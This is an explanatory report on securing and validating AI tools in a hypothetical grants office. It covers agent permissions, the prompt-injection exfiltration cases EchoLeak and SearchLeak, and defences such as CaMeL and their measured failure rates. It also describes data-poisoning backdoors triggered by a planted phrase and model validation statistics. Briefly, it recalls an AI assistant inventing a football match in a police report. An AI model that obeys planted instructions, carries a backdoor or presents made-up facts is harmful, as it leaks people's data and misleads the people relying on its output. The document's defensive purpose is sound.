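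The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) does not appear to have published a revision of Directive 505 since June. On 22 July 2026 the FAS list gave only the directive's original date, and on 30 July ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it. This evidence is weak, because an archive can keep a document after it lapses and NSPM-11 allowed 90 days for the new governance policy. A revision would not be surprising. In March, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported that the office was writing new standards to speed up adoption, and in April an earlier copy of the ODNI list carried a notice that the agencies' policies were under review.

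### Identity and permission for agents

Unlike the retrieval tool, which follows the same steps every time, an agent decides as it goes which files to open and which programs to use, so its owner cannot list in advance everything it will need. Suppose the grants office upgrades its assistant to look up records by itself, write letters to claimants and update claim files. A single service account would then be a bigger problem than before, because the agent can change records as well as read them, and the logs show only that "the assistant" acted.

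Letting the agent use each user's own login is better, but still gives it too much access. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of a NIST blog post from August 2026, explains why. A person uses their rights one action at a time, but an agent with the same rights can work across many tools very quickly, reach data nobody expected it to touch, and delete files or code. It may also find exposed passwords and use them to extend its access. If the agent signs in as the user, nobody can later tell which of them acted.

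The remedy is to give the agent its own identity and let the user delegate a limited part of their rights to it. The agent may do something only if the user may do it, the office has approved the agent for it, and the current task needs it. For example, an investigator with access to all three stores asks the agent to write to a claimant about a missing form. The task needs that claimant's file and correspondence, so the agent gets access to those but not to the investigations store. It cannot mention the investigation in the letter because it has never read about it. The permission expires when the letter is finished.

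Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets one system issue a program with a token, a digital pass that defines what the program may do. The token can last a few minutes and cover a single task. Early users of agents often grant broader and longer access instead. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that NIST's post criticised shared credentials, long-lived tokens and overly broad access. The post also criticised asking people to approve too many actions, because they start to click "yes" without reading. It describes one alternative, a "flight plan" that sets out in advance what the agent may do.

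NIST went further on 27 October 2026, when it published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should be accountable in its own right and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The most useful principle separates what an agent is allowed to do from what it tries to do. If other software makes the permission decision, prompt injection may change what the agent attempts without changing what it can reach.

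These are principles rather than a finished standard, and NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet all of them. A practical guide is to follow, but the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it in November as soliciting comments. Organisations probably won't have to start again when the guide is published. A NIST official quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* said that more of the project's respondents wanted to develop existing standards than to replace them.

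The scope set out by Booth and colleagues leaves out retrieval, so the project does not cover the grants office's present tool. NIST's work on security controls comes closer. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and an "overlay" selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* plans overlays for five uses: language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The first two match the office's language model and scoring model. (The project had "AI" in its name until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead.)

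The project has produced a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive models in January 2026, but its page lists no full draft of any overlay. The grants office has no reason to wait for one. Its most urgent repair is to remove access to the investigations store from an account that 380 people without clearance can use, and the existing catalogue already covers this under least privilege.

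## Guarding against manipulated inputs and leaks

Permission checks control which documents the grants office's assistant may read, but not what happens after it reads one. A claimant is entitled to send the office a letter, and the assistant has to read it to summarise the claim, so a letter with a planted instruction passes every check.

### Why instructions and data get mixed up

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. When the assistant summarises a claim, the sequence contains the office's standing instructions, the caseworker's request and passages from the claimant's letters. The model produces the words most likely to follow from all of it. Developers train models to give the office's instructions priority over a sentence in a letter, but this is a learned tendency, and the right wording can overcome it.

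Databases had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, such as in the name field, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he warned that the weakness may never go away completely and advised defenders to focus on limiting the damage.

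Tools for analysts are especially exposed to manipulated inputs because the people under analysis write much of what the tools read. Recruiters' tools read applicants' CVs, and fraud investigators' tools read suspects' emails. Applicants and suspects care about the conclusion and can guess that a machine will read their text. They may want the tool to reach a different conclusion, reveal other things it has read or, if it is an agent, take some action for them.

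### The three parts of a leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that an attacker can steal data through an AI tool when the tool meets three conditions: it can read private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can send data out.

Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. A tool that can read only published material has no secrets to steal. A tool that reads only what the office's own staff have written cannot receive instructions from an outsider. A tool that cannot send data out may still obey a planted instruction and collect secrets, but they stay inside the office.

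The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because a tool can send data out even if it cannot write emails. If the program that displays its answers loads pictures from the web, each request for a picture goes to an outside computer and can carry data. Links that the reader clicks and queries to outside search engines can also carry data out.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. They named it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email together with internal files, follow the instructions and write an answer that made the employee's software send confidential data to the attacker, without the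 employee clicking on anything.

Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read. Limiting an assistant to its user's access rights is still sensible, but it did not stop this attack. Microsoft had also installed a filter for planted instructions, another that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved web destinations. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the researchers got past all three.

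Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). It tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. The final fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Copilot now reportedly strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and Reddy and Gujral mention new options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists exploitation as "none".

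These changes closed particular routes, but Copilot can still combine private files with outside text, and researchers have kept finding new ways to get data out. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs. One click on a Microsoft link could have given an attacker the victim's emails, calendar and files, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports. Microsoft patched that flaw, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), and in August it patched another that Varonis had found, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). (The OECD marks both summaries as AI-generated.)

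### Trying to recognise the attack

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions or put a filter in front of it to catch them. These defences stop many crude attempts, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises that result as covering twelve defences, with attack success rates above 90%.

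Tests in 2026 gave similar results. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program that revises its attacks over six rounds, learning only whether each attempt succeeds. The filter PIGuard had blocked every attack in the standard test, but 28% of the revised attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got through. PIGuard and a similar filter also removed harmless text that the tools needed, so the tools' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by a quarter to a half. In the grants office, a filter like this might delete "please tell the caseworker to ring me before Friday".

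GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones resist prompt injection better. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker had the full query budget. A claimant at the grants office gets far fewer attempts and may wait weeks to learn whether one worked. These limits offer real protection, but less if the attacker can practise on the same commercial model elsewhere.

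*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One kind of filter, ordinary software that checked answers before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But the testers had planted those secrets, so the software was presumably set up to look for them. For the grants office, a filter on answers is therefore still a backup to other safeguards.

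An open-ended request such as "deal with this letter" is also riskier than a specific one such as "list the dates in this letter". With no defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the document, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request.

### Limiting what an attack can do

The alternative is to assume that some attacks will fool the model, and to design the tool so that those attacks can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees and recommends combining them.

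| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through documents, but the model can't read them either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
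| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no; a further step combines the answers | Distort the answer about their own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and acts without seeing outside text; a second reads the text but cannot act | Distort what the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, which then runs on the outside text | Distort the data that passes through the program |
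| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request after the model has turned it into a query, so it can't affect the answer | Influence the query |

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual model with the written program. Suppose an investigator asks an agent to write to a claimant about a missing form. A planning model receives only this request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program to find the file, extract the name of the missing form, draft the letter and send it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the file when the program calls for it. An instruction hidden in the file can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the file. The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from and can check it against a policy before every action. A policy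 might forbid putting anything from the investigations store in a letter.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on five models, in systems where one agent hands work to others. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The average hides large differences, since GPT-4.1 fell for 36.1% of the attacks without CaMeL and the newer GPT-5.5 for none. (The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still beat GPT-5.5.)

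On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, the protection reduced the share that the systems completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped to design CaMeL, but Ma and colleagues, who built a rival defence, broadly agree. Of the ten defences they tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of five models. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use for a given request, reduced completion of ordinary tasks by at most 7 points and still kept the success rate of attacks at 11% or less for every kind of request.

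CaMeL has two known gaps. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, all the attacks that still succeeded did so when one agent put outside text into its instructions to another. Passing such text through a separate channel reduced successful attacks to zero, with a further loss of 3.2 points.

The other gap is false data. A letter may contain no instructions, only a false bank account number that the agent mistakes for the real one. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks of this kind succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 23.1% with CaMeL in its normal mode. A filter trained to spot planted instructions caught none of the 108 examples. CaMeL with strict policies stopped them all, but someone has to write policies that cover every case, which is much harder in a working office than in a test.

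### The grants office's assistant

The assistant already meets two of Willison's conditions, because it reads confidential files and claimants' letters. The third depends on details the office may never have checked, such as whether the summary page loads pictures from the web. Caseworkers can also leak data by copying a sentence from a summary into a letter to the claimant.

The office can't keep out untrusted text, because it needs the tool to summarise claimants' letters. But the access limits it needs anyway, which block the investigations store and allow only one claimant's records at a time, also reduce the private data the tool can reach. A planted instruction could then expose little more than that claimant's own file, most of which the claimant wrote or received. The file might still contain a neighbour's tip-off, so the office should also stop the tool from sending data out.

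Summarising a claim requires no web access, so the assistant should have no outside connection, except to the vendor if the model runs on the vendor's computers. The summary page should show plain text, with no images loaded from the web or live links. If the office approves any outside destinations, it should check that none of them passes requests on to others, because an approved Microsoft service did this in EchoLeak.

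Upgrading to an agent that writes to claimants would meet all three conditions, and the attacker would be the claimant who receives the letters. The part of the agent that reads a claimant's letter should therefore be unable to send anything. It could choose the name of the missing form from a fixed list and pass it to a separate program that fills in a standard letter.

None of this stops a letter from distorting the summary. The closest parallel in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a tool that screens CVs. In one safer design, a separate copy of the model reduces each CV to fixed entries such as years of experience. An applicant can still exaggerate, but can't affect how the tool treats anyone else. The grants office could have a model extract dates, amounts and stated reasons from each letter. The claim's verification status should come from the office's own records, so that a hidden instruction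 to call it "fully verified" couldn't change it. The drawback is that fixed entries would leave out unexpected details, such as a claimant having missed a deadline while in hospital, so caseworkers would have to open the letters more often.

The office can also guard cheaply against instructions hidden in white type on a white page by turning each letter into an image and having software read the text back from it. The model then gets roughly what a person would see, and a caseworker who opens the letter can spot any instruction that remains.

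### Poisoned training data and tampered files

An attacker may also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, someone plants documents in the material from which a model learns. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the material, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With 250 planted documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest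 model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Such a model behaves normally until the phrase appears, so ordinary tests can miss the problem. Making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal, though, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. The results from further training an existing model are more relevant to most organisations. The phrase made that model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples rather than their share.

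If the grants office trained its language model on claimants' letters, an organised group could plausibly send 250 of them, or one for every 200 claims in a year. But the researchers wrote complete training examples, including the answer the model should learn to give. If the office pairs each letter with a summary by its own staff, the attacker controls only the letter, which probably makes the attack harder. The scoring model has a simpler problem. Its training data records uncaught fraudsters as honest claimants, so it learns to treat their methods as safe. For both models, the office should record where each training example came from and limit how many can come from one source.

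An attacker can also tamper directly with a finished model. An organisation that runs a freely available model on its own computers downloads it as a file, and someone may have altered the numbers in it. Some file formats can also carry program code that runs when the file is opened. The office should download from the original publisher, prefer a format that holds only numbers, and first open the file on a computer with no network connection. It should also compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with one the publisher has signed. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it, but not that the publisher's training data was clean.

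The office's own scoring model needs the same protection. If it is a formula with a few weights in a shared folder, anyone who can edit the folder can change who gets investigated. The office can store the fingerprint of the approved version where analysts can't edit it, and set the software to run only a model that matches it.

### Staff who paste text into public tools

An investigator can leak data without any attacker by pasting a suspect's file into a public chatbot, and isolating the office's own tool does not prevent this. The office can block known AI sites on its computers and scan outgoing text for claim numbers. The scan will miss a paraphrased file, and neither measure covers personal phones.

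Most people who do this probably want a quick summary, so a ban works better if the office also provides an approved tool that is nearly as convenient. The contract for that tool should state how long the vendor keeps the text and whether the vendor may use it to train models. The office also needs to hear about mistakes while it may still be possible to delete the conversation and warn the people whose data it contained, so any promise not to punish staff for declaring their tools should cover these mistakes too.

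## Testing a model before anyone relies on it

Even if the grants office repaired its permissions and blocked hidden instructions, it could still stop the wrong people's payments, because nobody has measured how often its two tools are wrong. Banks face the same problem with their credit and risk models. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve guidance on model risk, divides validation into three parts, which suit the office's scoring model better than its language model.

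### The three parts of validation

Validation begins with conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. The reviewer looks at the choice of data, the assumptions, the developers' judgement calls and the tests they ran. Suppose the grants office's score rises when a claimant changes bank accounts. A reviewer would ask why that should indicate fraud, and who else changes accounts, such as people leaving a violent partner. The reviewer would also ask what the analysts counted as fraud in the past data. If they counted every suspended claim, the model has learned to predict suspensions, including the mistaken ones. When a model is too complicated to reason through in this way, the Federal Reserve suggests measuring which inputs drive the output, or comparing the model with another one.

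Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. For example, the analysts could build the score from claims made in 2023 and 2024, run it on the claims from 2025, and count how many frauds it flags. A later year is a harder test for the model than claims set aside from 2023 and 2024, because fraudsters' methods and the office's forms may have changed. It is also closer to how the office will use the model. Banks set limits on how far results may drift from expectations, and they adjust or rebuild a model that exceeds them.

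The third part, monitoring, continues for as long as the model is in use. If the office raises its maximum grant and different people start applying, the share of honest claims that the model flags might rise from 5% to 8%. That would add 1,485 honest claimants to the year's flags, even though no one had changed the model.

### Effective challenge

All three parts depend on who does the checking. For "effective challenge", the Federal Reserve calls for expertise, independence and standing, and a reviewer needs all of these qualities. An expert who reports to the head of the fraud analysts may hesitate to delay the analysts' model. A senior manager can stop the model, but may not notice that the test claims were also in the training data. An outside consultant may notice and report the problem, but lack the standing to get anyone to act on it.

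The Federal Reserve also says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the organisation is structured. This helps a small office that can't afford a separate validation department, but it also makes it easier for a bank to let the developers' close colleagues do the review. The previous guidance, from 2011, was more specific. It suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their work and how critical their reviews were, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

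A useful way to test the grants office's score is to compare it with a rule that a caseworker could apply by hand, such as checking every claim with a bank account less than a month old. If the rule catches nearly as many frauds as the model, the office may not need it.

### What the guidance obliges banks to do

SR 26-2 imposes no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A footnote says they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor management of model risk. So a bank can skip a validation without breaking any rule in the guidance, but regulators may still act against it if the model then causes serious losses.

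The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. Sullivan & Cromwell list several ways it is looser than the 2011 text. For example, banks no longer have to review each model at least once a year or keep contingency plans for vendors' models.

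The 2011 text was also formally non-binding, but it repeatedly mentioned "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it. According to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the GAO concluded that the text was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules.

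None of this binds a grants office, which can take whatever is useful from both versions. The annual review is worth keeping for a model that affects people's income, because a review with a fixed date is harder to put off than one due "when appropriate".

Validation normally comes before first use, but the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before it can be validated. The bank should then give the model's limitations more attention, explain them to the people concerned, and restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. If a flood brings in thousands of emergency claims of a kind the scoring model has never handled, the office could use the score to decide which claims to read first, but forbid caseworkers to delay payments because of it. The guidance sets no deadline for a postponed validation. The office should set its own, because the emergency arrangement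 could otherwise easily become permanent.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose outcomes analysis shows that the scoring model flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest claims. That sounds like a good model. But of the office's 50,000 claims a year, only 500 are fraudulent, so the model flags 450 frauds and 2,475 of the 49,500 honest claims. The share of flags that are right is

450 ÷ (450 + 2,475) = 15.4%.

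About 17 of every 20 flagged claimants are honest, so a flag is a very poor reason to stop a payment. The model is still useful for choosing which files to read, because a flagged claim is about 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random.

The result depends heavily on how rare fraud is, which statisticians call the base rate. Developers often test a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases, because a random sample would contain very few frauds. The same model then looks far better than it will in the office:

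| | Test on 500 frauds and 500 honest claims | A year of real claims |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Honest claims flagged | 25 | 2,475 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 15% |

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The model classifies about 95% of the year's claims correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

The model would have to flag only 0.9% of honest claims, instead of 5%, for half its flags to be right while it still catches 90% of frauds. The analysts probably can't achieve that, but they can raise the score at which the model flags a claim. If a stricter threshold catches 70% of frauds and flags 1% of honest claims, the model flags 350 frauds and 495 honest claims, so 41% of its flags are right. The office misses 100 more frauds but checks 1,980 fewer honest claims. The manager who answers for the results should choose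 the threshold, and the analysts shouldn't make that choice by leaving the software on its default setting.

### What to tell the person who decides

A caseworker who hears that the model "catches 90% of fraud" may well conclude that a flagged claim is 90% likely to be fraudulent. The caseworker's page should therefore show how many flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent, as a count such as "About 3 in 20 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent." If the highest scores are more reliable, the page can give a separate figure for them, provided that someone has checked it against outcomes.

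The page should also explain what the score is for, which claims the analysts tested it on and when, and which kinds of claims they did not test. For example, if the test included no claims from self-employed people, a caseworker handling such a claim should know that. The manager needs different figures, including the 50 frauds the model misses and the 2,475 honest people whose claims it sends for checking.

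### How many cases a test needs

Results from a small test are less certain than they look. If the true error rate of the language model's summaries is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 summaries, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if the office checks 300 summaries and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this upper limit approximately.

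The scoring model flags 2,925 claims a year, and each one gets a summary. The last column shows how many of those summaries could be wrong even after a perfect test:

| Cases checked, with no errors | Error rate is probably below | Wrong summaries still possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 278 |
| 100 | 3% | 86 |
| 300 | 1% | 29 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |

A team that tries a tool on 30 files and finds no errors has learned little about its error rate. Even a single error raises the number of cases needed. One error in 300 cases supports only an error rate below about 1.6%, and the office would need about 475 cases with one error to support a rate below 1%.

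The test cases must be independent and typical of the real work. Three hundred letters written from the same template provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases, and so do 100 files summarised three times each. A result for all claimants may also be weak evidence about a particular group. If only 15 of the 300 files come from people who wrote in another language, finding no errors in those 15 is compatible with an error rate of up to 18% for that group.

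Testing for rare events takes the largest samples. A real office would know only how many fraudulent claims it has found, not that it receives 500 a year, so it couldn't be sure that its model catches 90% of them. It would have to investigate a random sample of the 47,075 claims that the model does not flag. If it checked 300 and found no fraud, the fraud rate among those 47,075 claims could still be almost 1%, or about 470 missed frauds, in which case the model would be catching fewer than half of all frauds. Even if the office checked 1,500 and found no fraud, the model could still be missing about 94 frauds, nearly twice the 50 that the office assumed.

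### What regulators offer for language models

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 leaves generative AI, which includes language models, and agents to the banks' own controls. In April the regulators promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of such systems "in the near future", according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks. The request was still only planned when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July, and the regulators do not seem to have issued it since. (The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another of the three regulators, has asked for views on its IT examinations, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports, but that is a separate exercise.)

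CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were already asking banks about human oversight, "kill switches" and whether tools could infer data beyond their authorised limits.

The American Banker article complained that the regulators had removed a framework that did not fit language models and put nothing in its place. On 4 November the OCC (2026) partly filled this gap with a framework for its own examiners, mainly for generative AI and agents. The framework suggests more independent validation where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. But Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The article's complaint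 therefore still partly holds.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that a bank may state the limits of a system "in terms that can be tested", one of the framework's suggestions that would help any organisation. For example, "lists every missed deadline in the office's records, and no others" gives a tester something to count, while "summarises claims accurately" is too vague to test. The OCC also notes that a tool approved for internal research may need another review before anyone bases decisions on it.

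### Why language models are harder to test

A fraud score eventually proves right or wrong, but a claim file can be summarised well in many ways, so a tester can't simply compare the tool's summary with a prewritten one. The tester has to decide in advance what counts as an error. The obvious kinds are a fact that isn't in the file, an important fact left out, and an inference presented as a fact, such as "attempted to conceal payments" when the file records two changes of bank account. The tester also has to check that each cited document exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. The first check would have caught the football match that an AI assistant made up for West Midlands Police. The second takes longer because someone has to read the document.

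Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a tool can summarize a file correctly once and get it wrong the next time. In the talk *An age of experimentation*, Dullien (2026), a security researcher at OpenAI, observes that software engineers are used to testing something once to see whether it still behaves as before. That habit is unsafe with language models, because a tool that gets a particular file wrong one time in five will pass a single test on it 80% of the time, and three tests in a row about half the time.

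The wording of a request can also affect the model's answer. "Summarise the problems with this claim" can lead the model to report problems even in a claim that has none. If caseworkers type their own requests, the tester should collect real ones and try several on each file. If the office uses one fixed request, the tester can concentrate on that, but must repeat the test when someone rewrites it.

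The vendor may also change the model. A test of the March version is weak evidence about the June version, even if the product's name is the same. Steptoe reports that, under the OCC's framework, a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary or when updates, new instructions or a vendor's changes alter a system's behaviour. The office's contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes and to keep the old version available long enough for the office to test the new one.

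Finally, a high score on a public test may partly reflect memorization, because developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, which can include published test questions and their answers. The office's own closed claims have never been public, so they are much safer test material unless the vendor has trained a model on them under a vague contract.

### Building a test set from past claims

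The grants office could test its language model as follows:

1. Someone outside the analysts' team draws 300 claims at random from those that the scoring model flagged in the past year and that caseworkers have since closed.
2. A caseworker who hasn't seen the tool's summaries reads each full file and lists the facts that a correct summary must contain. A second caseworker does the same for some of the files, to show how far competent people disagree.
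3. The tool summarises the files with the same settings, document connections and requests as in daily work.
4. Two people compare each summary with the list and record the errors by kind. They count a summary as wrong if it contains an error that could change the decision on the payment.
5. The manager compares the result with a pass mark chosen before the test.

Software can do some of the checking. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework specifically mentions false statements by AI about fees, rates and account status, and suggests verification where the stakes are higher. The grants office already has the correct dates and amounts on record, so a simple program can check them in every summary, during the test and afterwards. People can then spend their time on omissions and unsupported inferences, which are harder to find.

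Specialists withdrew 9% of the interview summaries in the Home Office pilot, which gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than that 2024 tool, and the pilot used different documents. But at the same rate, 263 of the grants office's 2,925 summaries would be wrong each year, and about 220 of those would concern honest claimants. A test on 300 files would find about 27 wrong summaries, which would put the true rate between 6% and 13%.

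A tool's error rate is easier to judge when compared with that of caseworkers doing the same task. The office could ask caseworkers to summarise some of the same files unaided, and have the people who mark the tool's summaries mark these too, without knowing whether a caseworker or the tool wrote each one. If the caseworkers get 12% wrong, a tool that gets 9% wrong may be an improvement, although its errors could be more serious or harder to spot.

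A random sample will contain few unusual files, so the office also needs a smaller set of difficult ones. These could involve two claimants with the same name, a deadline missed because of a hospital stay, or a letter with a planted instruction. The tester should also sign in as a caseworker without clearance and request summaries of claims under investigation, to see whether anything from the investigations store appears. The office should report these results separately, because the error rate on difficult files does not measure the rate in ordinary work.

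The analysts will want to fix whatever the test finds. If they rewrite the tool's instructions until all 300 summaries pass, they have shown only that the tool can handle those 300 files. The office therefore needs a second random set of 300 that the analysts never see. At half an hour per file, listing the facts for both sets takes 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one caseworker's time. The office can reuse the hidden set whenever the vendor changes the model, but it should replace the files from time to time as claims and rules change.

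## How well people catch errors in AI output

A test might show that the grants office's language model gets 9% of its summaries wrong. Fewer of those errors will harm claimants if caseworkers notice them before suspending payments. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes caseworkers less likely to notice them. Researchers have measured this bias among doctors, military cadets and the general public.

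### Measuring automation bias

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a caseworker suspends a payment over a missed deadline that was fabricated in the summary. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not flag a problem, as when a caseworker never learns of a claimant's hospital stay because it was left out of the summary.

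A common measure is overreliance, which *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person also gives. This overstates the AI's effect, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. A better measure compares people's accuracy when the AI's advice is wrong with their accuracy when they get no advice. Suppose caseworkers decide 80 of 100 difficult claims correctly without an AI summary, but only 60 when the summary points to the wrong decision. Their overreliance is 40%, but the wrong summaries lowered their accuracy by only 20 percentage points.

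Many experiments instead compare wrong advice with correct advice, which produces larger differences. If correct summaries raised the caseworkers' score to 95, the gap between correct and wrong summaries would be 35 points, but 15 of those would come from the help that correct summaries gave.

People can also rely on AI too little. A caseworker who ignores every summary avoids automation bias but gets no benefit from the tool.

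### Wrong advice to medical professionals

The largest effect comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

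These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that is the closest parallel to the grants office's language model. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o. Half received its ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM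 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Since only half the cases came with flawed advice, the difference on those cases may have been nearer 28 points.

All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, so such a course does not prevent the problem. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may be the benefit of correct advice that the second group didn't get, and the share due to automation bias is unknown.

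### Experiments in national security

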